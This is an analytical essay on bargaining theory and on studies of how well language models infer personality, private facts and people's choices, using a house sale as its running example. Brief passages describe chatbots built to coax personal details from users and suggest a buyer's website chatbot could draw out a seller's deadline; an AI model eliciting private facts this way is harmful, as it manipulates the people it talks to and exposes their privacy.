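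Most home buyers can't make a single final offer, because the seller can reply with one of her own. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of haggling, the two sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay shrinks what a deal is worth to them. As Liang and Xu (2026) explain in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the split depends on how patient the two sides are relative to each other. If a deal keeps a fraction a of its value for the buyer after each round and a fraction b for the seller, and the buyer makes the first offer, his share of the gains is

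(1 − b)/(1 − ab)

If delay costs both of them 2% a round, a and b are both 0.98, and he gets about half the gains. If it costs her 10% a round, b is 0.90, and he gets 85%. In the model, both sides know these costs. A buyer who wrongly thought delay cost her only 2% would offer her about half the gains, though she would have accepted 15%.

Whether a threat works also depends on what she believes about him. Suppose they have signed a contract at $404,000, and on 30 August he says he will walk away unless she takes off $10,000. If he leaves, she expects to end up with $380,000, which is $24,000 less than the contract price (ignoring any deposit she could keep). Giving in costs her $10,000 for certain, so she should do it only if she thinks the chance that he will leave is more than 10/24, or about 42%. If dread of the empty house makes his leaving feel another $16,000 worse, the threshold falls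 to 10/40, or 25%, and she may give in to a threat she would otherwise reject.

She has reason to doubt him, because the house is worth $420,000 to him and he would lose $16,000 by leaving. However well he understands her fears, his threat is no more believable. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) suggested making such a statement true by arranging to lose something if one backs down. His example was a house buyer who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than a certain price. Once the seller has seen proof of the bet, she knows he would rather leave than pay more.

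Both sides can try to commit to a demand, and if both succeed, they may be unable to reach a deal. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models this contest formally, with commitment coming from the cost of conceding. In the model, bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately, but strangers may face delay.

### How the other side can respond

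The ticket buyer in the pricing model does nothing to protect herself. If she knows that the seller is studying her, she can try to hide what the ticket is worth to her, but he may draw conclusions from her silence. Ali and colleagues examine a buyer who can either prove exactly what a product is worth to her or reveal nothing. In one stable outcome, the seller assumes that anyone who stays silent places the highest possible value on the product, so every buyer reveals her value and he takes the whole gain from the sale. In another, every buyer stays silent and the seller charges the ordinary price of $50. No stable outcome leaves any buyer better off than she would be if the seller could not personalize prices.

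Buyers can do better if they can prove part of the truth. In another of the paper's examples, each buyer shows only which of a series of ranges contains their value: $50 to $100, $25 to $50, $12.50 to $25, and so on. The seller does best by charging the bottom of that buyer's range, so everyone buys. His average profit rises from $25 to $33.33, and the buyers' average benefit rises from $12.50 to $16.67. Buyers need proof, which a trusted intermediary could supply, because if their word were enough, they would all claim to be in a low range.

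Some buyers may manage to bluff anyway. Suppose the program labels every honest buyer correctly, but half of those in the upper half have learned to write like people with little to spend. The seller's gain over knowing nothing falls from $6.25 to $1.56. His best price for people labelled "lower half" rises from $25 to $37.50, so the bluffers also raise the ticket price for the buyers they imitate.

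A buyer with a choice of sellers is in a much stronger position. Ali and colleagues also describe a case with two competing firms, each of which charges 2 when they know nothing about the customer. A customer who strongly prefers one firm hides this preference from her favourite but proves it to the other firm. The other firm cuts its price to zero to try to win her, so her favourite can charge only 1. In this example, disclosure at least halves the price for every customer.

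She can also refuse to deal. Many people would rather go without than accept a price that leaves them only a cent better off, but the model assumes that she will accept any price below what the ticket is worth to her. If buyers who notice that the seller has fitted the price to them won't pay more than 80% of what the ticket is worth to them, exact knowledge earns him $40 instead of $50. But the prospect of a refusal changes his offer only if he believes she would refuse, just as the home seller has to believe the buyer's threat.

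An agent can help with this, for example if the seller gives him written orders not to accept less than $400,000. An agent also keeps the buyer from reading the seller's own messages. Liang and Xu point out that someone who delegates to an AI agent can instruct it to bargain as if she could easily wait, whether or not she can. In their experiments, the level of patience stated in the prompts was the strongest single influence on how AI agents split the gains. But both agents knew the stated figures, so the experiments didn't test whether an opponent would believe a desperate seller's agent that acted patient.

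### Small gains across many bargains

A 60% label adds 42 cents to one ticket sale, which wouldn't cover a minute of the seller's time. A company that made ten million such sales would earn an extra $4.2 million, if labelling each buyer cost much less than 42 cents. *Third Degree Price Discrimination Under Costly Information Acquisition*, a 2024 paper, models a monopolist who buys information about her customers. If the information is free, she charges each customer the most they would pay. As it becomes extremely expensive, she stops sorting customers and charges everyone the same price.

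Automation lowers the cost of bargaining as well as the cost of information. Liang and Xu note that it lets firms negotiate with suppliers that were not worth negotiating with individually, and that Walmart has used AI agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. A company that negotiates with that many suppliers will also meet more people who simply state their deadline.

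Sorting customers into groups can add only a limited amount to a seller's earnings. *Third-Degree Price Discrimination Versus Uniform Pricing* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, one well-chosen price earns at least half of what a seller could make by setting the best price for each group. The ticket seller's $25 is exactly half of what he would earn with exact knowledge.

Mistakes also add up across many sales. Suppose a company's labels are right 60% of the time but it believes they are right 80% of the time. It will charge buyers labelled "lower half" $31.25 when it should charge them $41.67. Its average profit will be $24.77 per sale, which over ten million sales comes to $2.3 million less than if it had ignored the labels. A company of that size can discover the error by charging a few thousand customers random prices and comparing the results with its labels. Someone buying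 one house can't run such a test on the seller.

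## Tests of how well AI infers personality and private facts

Researchers can check a model's personality scores against volunteers' questionnaires, but a home buyer can't do the same for a program's conclusions about a seller. The correlations between scores and questionnaires range from slightly below zero to .64, and they seem to depend more on the text the models were given than on which model was used.

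### Facebook posts and chatbots that ask questions

In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred personality from about 3,400 words of status updates per person. Their scores averaged r = .29 overall, with GPT-4 at .31 and GPT-3.5 at .27, and the gap was not statistically significant on any trait. GPT-4 did best on openness (.33) and worst on conscientiousness (.26). An earlier program trained to read personality from social media posts averaged .37, so the language models came fairly close without any training for the task.

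Both models rated women higher than men on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, but on the questionnaires women scored higher only on agreeableness and neuroticism. The models may have been applying a stereotype, or women may have posted in a way that looks open and diligent. But the correlations hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for gender, so the models' accuracy didn't come from guessing gender.

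The GPT-4 chatbot that drew people out in conversation averaged r = .443, but its accuracy varied by trait. With users who could chat however they liked, the correlations ranged from .245 to .640. By Dunlap's formula, the chatbot would put people in the correct half 58% of the time on its worst trait and 72% of the time on its best. Peters and colleagues divided their 566 participants among six combinations of chatbot and user instructions, so each of these figures comes from only about 94 people. With so few people, a measured correlation of .245 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about .04 to .43, and some of the difference between traits is probably due to chance.

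The average is more trustworthy, and a later experiment gave similar results. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, 33 people had a guided conversation with a chatbot, and the chatbot's personality scores correlated with their questionnaire scores at .38 to .58.

### Recorded interviews

The least encouraging results come from interviews conducted by people rather than chatbots. *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 555 American adults who had joined studies of how people cope with events such as illness or stress at work. Interviewers asked all of them the same five questions, on topics such as their daily activities and a difficult experience. Participants also filled in a personality questionnaire with only two statements per trait, and 518 completed it properly.

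Four models read the transcripts: GPT-5-Mini and GPT-4.1-Mini (small versions of OpenAI's 2025 models), Meta's Llama 3.3 and a reduced version of DeepSeek-R1. The highest correlation for any trait was .25, for GPT-4.1-Mini on conscientiousness, which is enough to place people in the correct half (upper or lower) for that trait about 58% of the time. A negotiator might want to know whether someone "gets nervous easily", but GPT-5-Mini's ratings for that statement had a correlation of −.10 with people's own ratings, slightly worse than random guessing.

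The researchers also sorted the scores into low, moderate and high, and the models matched people's own class between 23% and 49% of the time. To allow for lucky matches, they calculated Cohen's kappa:

κ = (share of matches − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

The highest kappa was .11. If chance alone would produce 40% matches, a kappa of .11 means 47%.

A more lenient measure counts a score as correct if it is at most one class off, so "moderate" always counts as correct. Figures on this measure were as high as 100%. Llama 3.3 reached 100% on three traits when prompted to reason step by step, but that prompt had mostly moved its scores to the middle.

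Poor prompting doesn't seem to explain the weak results. In *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) trained models on the questionnaire scores from the same interviews and fitted regressions to numerical summaries of the transcripts, but every correlation stayed below .26. The training set was small, though, at about 400 people. InterviewBERT, which was built from more than 3 million job interview transcripts, averaged .37 on a related set of traits, according to *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*.

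Some of the weakness may come from how the researchers measured the traits and prepared the data. The questionnaire had only two statements per trait, so its scores are noisy. In classical test theory, the highest possible r is the square root of the questionnaire's reliability, which is how well it would agree with a repeat of itself. If that reliability were .60, a perfect judge would reach .77, and the best score of .25 would correspond to .32 against an error-free measure, which is still weak.

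The researchers also removed punctuation and common English words from the transcripts, using a standard list that includes "not". If the models received this version, their input for "I'm not a nervous person" would have been something like "nervous person".

The openness scores also look odd. About 400 participants rated themselves high on having an active imagination, one of the two statements for openness, yet only about 50 scored high on openness overall. Agreeing with the other statement, "has few artistic interests", indicates low openness, so its rating has to be reversed before the two are averaged. Skipping that step would push most people's scores towards the middle, as seems to have happened here. Nothing in the paper confirms this mistake, and it couldn't fully explain the models' poor results, because they also did badly on the individual statements, which need no reversing.

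Zhu, Li and colleagues instead attribute the errors to models treating a person's circumstances as signs of their character. One participant described a week full of recruitment events, group activities and friends. The model gave this person 4.5 out of 5 for extraversion, but their questionnaire score was 2.0. Because the interviews were about recent experiences, an introvert who had a busy social week could appear extraverted.

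This error may matter less to a negotiator, who usually cares more about a person's circumstances than their character. But the interview studies scored the models only on traits, so they don't show how well the models understood those circumstances.

### Diaries, streams of thought and a wider set of measures

*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, March 2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues gave seven commercial language models people's spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The models' scores agreed with self-reports about as well as, or better than, several established methods did, including programs trained for the purpose, ratings by people who know the person, and short questionnaires that people answer repeatedly during their daily lives.

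The scores also predicted people's daily behaviour and mental health outcomes. This is stronger evidence than agreement with a questionnaire, which self-flattery can inflate.

Averaging the scores of all seven models gave the best agreement with self-reports. Averaging helps when models make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, but models share many of their mistakes. In the interview study, three models' trait scores agreed with one another at between .54 and .76, where 1 is perfect agreement, though none agreed with the people themselves above .30. So if a buyer asks three chatbots about a seller and gets the same answer each time, the second and third answers should add little to the buyer's confidence.

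Researchers in St Petersburg tested a wider range of characteristics. Global Times' *SPbU scientists test how accurately AI can create psychological profile of person* (2026) reports that 645 people answered interview questions and took tests covering 38 measures, including personality traits, values, moral attitudes and views on possessions. Five language models read each interview and predicted that person's test answers. The models identified extraversion relatively well but had more trouble with anxiety, the pursuit of pleasure, and views on fairness. The article gives no accuracy figures, so "relatively well" could mean a correlation of .3 or .6.

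The characteristics that are difficult to infer would help most in a negotiation. A buyer who knows that a seller worries easily and cares about fair treatment would write her a different letter than a buyer who knows that she likes parties.

### ChatGPT histories

*Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) used ChatGPT conversations that people had held for their own purposes, rather than interviews or diaries produced for researchers. The researchers collected 62,090 conversations from 668 users in the United States and Britain, who also took a personality test. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, by training it further on conversations labelled with the users' test results.

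Geekweek's *AI poprawnie odgaduje osobowość na podstawie czatów. Może tobą manipulować* reports that the program's accuracy ranged from 35.0% to 61.8%, depending on the data. The program chose among three classes for each trait, so the lowest figure is barely better than the 33.3% expected from random guessing among equally large classes. The press reported the outcome as a success. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, gives an accuracy of up to 61%.

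If the classes differed in size, the baseline is higher than a third. Two signs suggest that the baseline for the 61.8% was higher. First, under the bell-curve assumptions behind Dunlap's formula, and with equal thirds, a correlation of .44 gives about 47% accuracy. Reaching 61.8% would take a correlation of about .75, which is higher than any other study here has found. Second, Cögendez and colleagues highlight a 44% gain over the baseline in accuracy for extraversion, in conversations about relationships and personal reflection. From a baseline of 33.3%, that gain would give only 48% accuracy. If it was their largest gain, the baseline behind the 61.8% must have been at least 43%.

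Cögendez and colleagues claim only that the program beat random guessing "in multiple cases". That is believable and fits the .12 that Peters and colleagues got from their plain assistant, since most requests for recipes or code reveal little about a person. But RoBERTa-base is far less capable than the chatbots people were talking to, so a newer model might infer more from the same conversations.

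### Why the results differ

Whether the system may ask questions makes the clearest difference, as the gap between .12 and .44 in the experiment by Peters and colleagues showed. No other comparison in this research isolates a single cause as well. The human interviewers in the Kent State recordings also asked questions, but they asked everyone the same five, which were meant to find out how people cope with stress.

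More text improves accuracy up to a point. When GPT-4.1-Mini was given only the first 100 words of an interview, its scores had correlations below .06 with self-reports on most traits. With 1,000 words, the correlations reached .22 for agreeableness and .21 for conscientiousness. With the full transcripts, which averaged nearly 3,000 words, the correlations fell and the errors grew. In the Facebook study, accuracy levelled off well before the models had processed all 200 updates. Desmarais reports that longer ChatGPT histories gave better results, perhaps because years of conversations cover more of a person's life than one interview does.

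Such a system can mislead its user when a text is too short, because the model still returns a score. According to a 360info commentary on another test of ChatGPT-4, the model does not reliably detect when it has too little information. A buyer who pastes in a 100-word email from the seller will get five trait scores that are almost useless.

The subject of a text also affects how easily AI can infer each trait. Zufferey told Infobae (*¿La inteligencia artificial puede deducir la personalidad de los usuarios*, 2026) that people reveal more about their extraversion when they discuss relationships with a chatbot, and more about their conscientiousness when they discuss religion, because religion raises questions of duty. This may be why the studies disagree about which traits are easiest to infer.

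| Text and reader | Easier to infer | Harder to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook posts, GPT-4 | Openness, extraversion, agreeableness | Conscientiousness |
| Recorded interviews, GPT-4.1-Mini | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism, openness, extraversion |
| Interviews in St Petersburg, five models | Extraversion | Anxiety, pursuit of pleasure, views on fairness |
| ChatGPT histories, as Desmarais reports them | Agreeableness, emotional stability | Conscientiousness |
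| ChatGPT histories, as Infobae reports them | Extraversion, neuroticism | Agreeableness, openness |

The last two rows describe the same study. The two articles agree on neuroticism, since emotional stability is its opposite, but they contradict each other on agreeableness. Geekweek's account matches Desmarais's. Conscientiousness is the easiest trait to infer in one study and the hardest in two others, so a user can't assume that a model will be good at inferring a particular trait regardless of the text.

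Models also tend to rate people too favourably. When ChatGPT read texts by the 155 Czech participants mentioned earlier, its ratings skewed positive on every trait. In the Kent State interviews, all four models gave too many high scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness, although the possible scoring mistake would exaggerate this. Mediafax's *Ce personalitate cred că au chatboții AI?* describes research at the University of Mainz in which people wrote about their interests, their hopes for the future and how they react to stress. The chatbots tended to rate these writers higher on openness and self-esteem than human raters did.

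The bias is not always flattering. Neuroticism scores were inflated in the Facebook study, and GPT-4's scores in the conversation experiment were generally too low. GPT-4.1-Mini rated fewer than 100 of the interviewed people high on imagination, while about 400 had rated themselves high. Zhu, Li and colleagues suggest that training chatbots to be helpful and polite also makes them describe people as closer to a pleasant, articulate type. That would explain why some ratings are too generous, but not why others are too harsh.

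A company with thousands of customers can remove a model's constant bias by comparing each score with the average. A buyer dealing with one seller has no average to compare with, so if a model rates her 4 out of 5 for agreeableness, he can't tell whether she is unusually accommodating or the model gives nearly everyone a 4.

### Compared with friends and strangers

Strangers can also judge someone's traits quite accurately from their bedroom, taste in music or social media profile, according to research cited in the Facebook study. So a fair test of a language model gives the model and the human judges the same material.

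In the Czech experiment, human raters and ChatGPT read the same texts, and ChatGPT's estimates were competitive with the raters'. This suggests that language models are only moderately accurate partly because a text reveals little to anyone. It also means that a negotiator can learn roughly as much by reading the messages carefully himself as by using a model, but the model can read thousands of people's messages in an afternoon.

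Wright and colleagues used a more demanding comparison, because ratings by people who know someone usually agree with that person's self-reports much more than strangers' ratings do. In the study of Likes, for instance, Facebook friends' ratings had a correlation of .49 with self-reports. Seven models matched this kind of benchmark from short texts, which is probably the best evidence that language models can read personality well.

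But a friend also knows things that agreement on five trait scores doesn't measure. A friend of the home seller knows about the new job and that she turned down an offer last year because the buyer was rude to her.

### Models that nobody has tested

The newest models named in these studies are GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5, both from 2025. None reports results for the leading models of autumn 2026, which are OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The interview studies also used small or reduced versions of models, which companies offer because they are cheap to run.

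Existing comparisons are only weak evidence of how much a stronger model would help. GPT-4 was slightly better than GPT-3.5 at reading Facebook posts, but GPT-5-Mini was no better than the older GPT-4.1-Mini at reading interviews. If a text contains little about a trait, a more capable model can't find much more in it. A stronger model might gain more where it can choose its own questions, because it could notice vague answers and follow up on them. GPT-4's result of .44 came from very simple instructions and a 15-message conversation, and Peters and colleagues regard it as a lower bound.

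### Private facts

A private fact, such as a person's income or illness, has a right answer, so a test of whether a model can infer it doesn't depend on how well people know themselves. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich collected real Reddit profiles and had language models infer facts about the users. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 can infer your income, location or gender from chats*, GPT-4 did this with high accuracy. The models drew their conclusions from the posts they were given, rather than recalling information about the users from their training data.

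Someone selling her house might ask an online forum, without mentioning the sale, which nurseries near a certain Denver hospital have places from September. Readers can guess that she has a small child, is moving to Denver to work at the hospital, and has to leave by September. A model with broad general knowledge can make the same guesses, and can do this for every post she has written. Combining the guesses also narrows the possibilities, since only a few people may fit a particular hospital, city and month.

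People often tell chatbots private facts outright. Geekweek ranks the kinds of personal information in the 668 ChatGPT histories by frequency. Work and education come first, then lifestyle and habits, then wealth and pay. Diagnoses of physical illness are sixth, ahead of home location, and mood and mental state are eighth. Sexual orientation and criminal records are near the bottom, below account passwords. ChatGPT's saved memories contain some of the same kinds of facts.

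A program that looks for diagnoses people have typed can be right nearly always, but guessing a diagnosis from indirect clues is much less reliable when the illness is rare. Suppose that 2% of users have some condition, and a program detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 users, it flags 180 who have the condition and 490 who don't, so only 27% of the people it flags are ill. If it instead flags only users who mention their diagnosis, and wrongly flags one healthy person in a thousand, about 95% of its flags are correct, even if it finds the same 180 people. High accuracy on common attributes such as gender is therefore weak evidence that a model can infer rare ones.

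*Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?* (2026) compared 19,930 ChatGPT messages from 168 users with their answers to a questionnaire about attachment style, which describes how people behave in close relationships. Users with high attachment anxiety, who tend to fear rejection, depended more on ChatGPT and engaged with it more emotionally. The paper warns that attachment style leaves visible traces in what people type and that someone could exploit them. None of these studies comes closer to detecting a fear in ordinary messages, but this one found an average difference between groups, which may be too small to identify any one user as anxious.

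A system that can ask questions can draw out private facts instead of waiting for people to leave traces of them. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues built chatbots to extract personal details, and users revealed them. A chatbot on a buyer's website could ask the home seller where she is moving and when she needs to be there. Both questions would sound like ordinary politeness, but her answers would reveal her deadline.

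## Tests of predicting a person's beliefs and choices

A buyer who knows that the seller must leave by the end of August still doesn't know how she will respond to an offer of $399,000. He could build a digital twin of her from everything he knows about her and use it to predict her response. Researchers have compared several thousand such twins with the people they imitate, mostly on surveys and simple games.

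### Building and scoring a twin

Researchers usually build a twin without training a model. They put data about a person into an existing model's prompt, tell the model to imitate that person, and ask it a question. The data may be a few demographic facts, a paragraph of self-description, hundreds of survey answers or the transcript of a long interview. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes every twin as "lossy", because no set of inputs captures a whole person.

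The real person answers the same question, and the researcher compares the two answers. For questions with fixed options, accuracy is often the share of exact matches. For numerical scales, a common formula is

accuracy = 1 − (average gap between twin and person) / (range of the scale)

If someone answers 3 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 5, the twin is off by 2 points out of a possible 6 and scores 67%.

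People who take the same survey twice also change some of their answers, and it would be unfair to expect a twin to match a woman better than she matches herself. Normalised accuracy allows for this:

normalised accuracy = twin's accuracy / person's accuracy in repeating their own answers

Both measures can be high for a program that has no information about the individuals it is predicting. Suppose ten home sellers rate their worry about the house standing empty from 1 to 7, and answer 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 7. A program that predicts 4 for everyone is off by 0.9 points on average, so its accuracy is 85%. If the sellers' answers shift by 0.6 points on average when they repeat the questionnaire, their consistency is 90%, and the program's normalised accuracy is 94%. Its largest error is for the seller who answered 7, whom a buyer would most like to identify.

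A program that rates all ten sellers exactly one point too low still puts them in the right order. Its accuracy is 83%, slightly worse than answering 4 every time, but its correlation with the real answers is 1, while a constant answer has no correlation with them.

### Two-hour interviews

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of digital twins. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, first about their life stories and then about their views on current issues. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. Participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. They also took a personality test and played games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

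Twins given the interview transcript matched 68.85% of people's survey answers. People matched 81.25% of their own earlier answers, so the twins' normalised accuracy was 0.85 (68.85 / 81.25). This can be misread as 85% of answers being correct.

In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 and added a more informative comparison, a program that gives each question's most common answer.

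| Source of the prediction | Answers matched | Normalised accuracy | Progress from the most common answer to the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

The last column is the most useful for judging how much a twin captures about an individual. By that measure, a model given a two-hour interview with a person gets halfway to that person's own consistency. A twin given only someone's age, gender, race, ideology and party matched about 61% of answers, barely more than always guessing the most common answer does.

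A short conversation gives most of the benefit. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the full transcript with bullet points reduced accuracy to 68.7%, so the model was mainly using what people said rather than how they said it. A buyer who takes good notes probably loses little by not recording the seller.

Some of this success is retrieval, since the interviews directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten, even after the researchers removed 27 questions that resembled the interviewer's. For about four in ten, the interview contained information the model could reason from. For example, if someone said they were a full-time student, the model could infer that they probably had no supervisor at work.

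The twins did much worse at the games, which were the tests most like bargaining. In one, a player decides how much money to share with a stranger. In others, players decide whether to trust or cooperate with someone who could take advantage of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins with both interview and survey data had an error of 0.29. Using the average choice as the prediction for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people repeating the games differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. So hours of self-description did not measurably help the model predict what people did with real money. Park and colleagues attribute this to the twins playing more like calculating, self-interested agents than people do.

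Park and two of his co-authors founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, and another co-author owns shares in it. They collected the data before founding the company but revised the paper afterwards. The paper nevertheless includes the weak results on the games.

### Five hundred questions

Researchers outside the Stanford group can't check twins built from the interviews, because the transcripts are private. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a data set that anyone can use. Its 2,058 American participants answered 500 questions over several weeks, covering personality, reasoning ability, attitudes to money and willingness to buy 40 products. The researchers held back the product questions and some classic experiments on judgement, and built twins from the other answers.

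The twins' accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 81.7% for people repeating their own answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of 88%, but random guessing scored 59.2%, or 72% when normalised. The twins therefore closed 56% of the gap between random guessing and people's own consistency.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave these twins a harder test. They invited the same participants to 19 new studies that measured 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. They also ran the model with less information about each person, or none.

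| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with the real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random numbers, no model) | 62.9% | .00 |
| The question, with no personal data | 73.4% | .08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | .15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | .20 |

Predictions based on 500 answers were 1.4 percentage points more accurate than predictions made without personal data. Their advantage over predictions based on the 14 demographic facts was too small to distinguish from chance. The answers helped more with telling people apart, but by Dunlap's formula, a correlation of .20 places someone in the correct half of the population only about 56% of the time.

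The model seems to have stayed too close to its default answers. Twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was also closer to the answer the model gave without personal data than to that of the person it was imitating.

The correlation of .20 is not directly comparable with the .86 that Park and colleagues report for twins predicting personality because, as Peng and colleagues point out, the Stanford group calculates correlations differently. It compares the pattern of one person's answers across questions, whereas Peng and colleagues compare different people's answers to one question. A model can score well on the first method by predicting typical answers. In the Twin-2K-500 sample, the average scores out of 5 were 4.00 for agreeableness, 3.93 for conscientiousness, 3.75 for openness, 2.87 for extraversion and 2.71 for neuroticism.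 Someone who scores 4.2, 3.5, 4.5, 2.0 and 3.2 on these traits is more imaginative, more withdrawn and more anxious than average, yet their profile has a correlation of .74 with the average one. In the Stanford study, twins that had only demographic facts reached .73, although their errors were as large as if they had predicted the average scores for everyone.

The two groups also disagree about whether twins capture individuals. With Claude Opus 5.5 and the full data, Park and colleagues found that a twin matched its own person on 73% of answers, compared with 64% for the model's impersonal answers, the reverse of what Peng and colleagues saw. A better model may explain part of this, though when Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, neither beat GPT-4.1, whose best correlation was .23. A likelier explanation is that the Stanford twins answered questions about settled attitudes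 after seeing the person's answers to other questions from the same survey, while the Columbia twins faced situations unlike anything in their data. A seller considering a particular offer is in a new situation, so the Columbia result is probably the better guide to how well a twin would predict her reply.

### From 20 answers to nine questionnaires

A negotiator is more likely to have a rough personality profile of someone than 500 of their survey answers. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much language models can predict from such a profile. For each of 816 Chinese participants, the models received only the person's answers to a 20-item Big Five questionnaire and had to fill in nine other questionnaires, on subjects such as anxiety, stress, resilience and intolerance of uncertainty.

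The researchers then calculated how strongly the scales correlated with each other among the real participants and among the simulated ones. The two sets of correlations agreed closely, with an R² (share of variance explained) above .88. This R² measures how well the simulation reproduced the correlations between scales, not how accurately it predicted each person's scores, although the paper's abstract concludes that language models can "precisely predict individual participants' psychological traits".

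Suppose that among real people, neuroticism has correlations of .2, .3, .4 and .5 with four other scales. A model simulates the same people, and the correlations come out as .28, .42, .56 and .70. Each is 1.4 times the real one, so the R² between the two sets of correlations is 1. Yet even the best prediction from neuroticism alone can't have a correlation above .5 with any of the four scales. At .5, it places a person on the correct side of the median 67% of the time. The model reproduces the tendency of anxious people to dislike uncertainty, but it can't identify the anxious people who don't mind it from their neuroticism scores.

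Every model in the study exaggerated the correlations, which made the simulated participants more consistent than the real ones. Gemini 2.5's simulated correlations were about 1.42 times as strong as the real ones. Liu and colleagues think the models leave out the random error in people's answers. A simpler cause may also contribute: a model that has to derive answers to nine questionnaires from the same 20 answers tends to make the results move together.

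Liu and colleagues also correlated each model's predictions with people's real scores, and the models that exaggerated most predicted best. They treat this as a secondary measure because the true link between the Big Five and each scale limits how good the predictions can be. That is fair for testing whether a model understands how traits relate, but a negotiator who has only a personality profile faces the same limit.

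### Simulated disputes

Unlike these tests, *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) looks at arguments between two people. It compares 248 typed disputes between people with disputes that language models acted out. In each dispute, a buyer and a seller argue about a jersey ordered online for a sick nephew, and negotiate over a refund, an apology and the removal of negative reviews.

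The researchers used GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They gave each simulated party a Big Five profile from the range found among the human participants. Each profile was written as 15 adjectives, some strengthened with "very" or softened with "a bit". The study therefore tests whether a trait affects a model's behaviour as it affects people's, not whether a model can predict one person's behaviour.

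In all three models, agreeable parties got worse results for themselves. Among people, no trait predicted how well they did. Neurotic people were less likely to accept an offer, and people facing a neurotic opponent were more likely to accept one, but none of the models reproduced either pattern.

The human patterns are uncertain. Kwon and colleagues ran 90 tests, relating ten trait scores (five for each party) to nine measures of behaviour. Four or five would be statistically significant by chance at the usual threshold, and seven were in the human data. Claude also had seven, Gemini had 11 and GPT-4o mini had 18, though GPT-4o mini acted out twice as many disputes as the others, which makes small effects easier to detect. One plausible explanation is that a model told to be "very" agreeable gives in throughout, while a person who is agreeable on a questionnaire may still fight hard for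 a refund.

The models also made more proposals and concessions than people, who relied most on statements of fact. GPT-4o mini escalated readily and Claude mostly de-escalated, so the choice of model can affect how combative a simulated opponent is, regardless of how the real opponent behaves. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may simulate people better.

### Beliefs, hopes and fears

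Political beliefs have had the most direct testing, because the General Social Survey asks about so many of them. AI twins tend to make people's views too consistent with their ideology. In the 2026 revision by Park and colleagues, the average correlation between people's attitudes and their ideology was .26, compared with .57 for twins given only demographic facts and .38 for twins given interview and survey data. A campaigner who relied on such twins would miss many conservatives who hold some liberal views, and those conservatives may be the most open to persuasion.

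Digital twins can also be politically biased. About 45% of the Twin-2K-500 participants supported more deportations, but 74% of their twins opposed them. Park and colleagues later found almost no bias with Claude Opus 5.5, so the problem may have shrunk.

Another question in that data set described a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their twins did. The twins answered as if they had compared the odds. Many people apparently dread causing their own death more than the flu, and someone trying to persuade them would need to know that.

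On moral beliefs there is little to go on beyond the St Petersburg study, whose models had trouble with views on fairness.

None of these studies asked a model to predict what someone hoped for or feared in a decision they were about to make. The questionnaires on anxiety and uncertainty measure lasting tendencies. One of the Columbia outcomes, how little control people felt they had, is closer to a passing fear. For that outcome, the full data raised the correlation from .11 to .56 but hardly changed accuracy. Peng and colleagues chose this outcome as an illustration because the contrast was unusually sharp, so it isn't typical of the other 163.

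*PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) comes closest to testing whether models can predict a specific worry, in this case about privacy. It had nine recent models predict how 1,000 people from five earlier studies answered questions about sharing data with AI systems. The models received facts about each person's background, experience with AI and stated concerns about privacy. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4% of the time. Random guessing would have been right a little over 20% of the time, because most questions had four or five options and only exact matches counted. Larger models and longer reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy.

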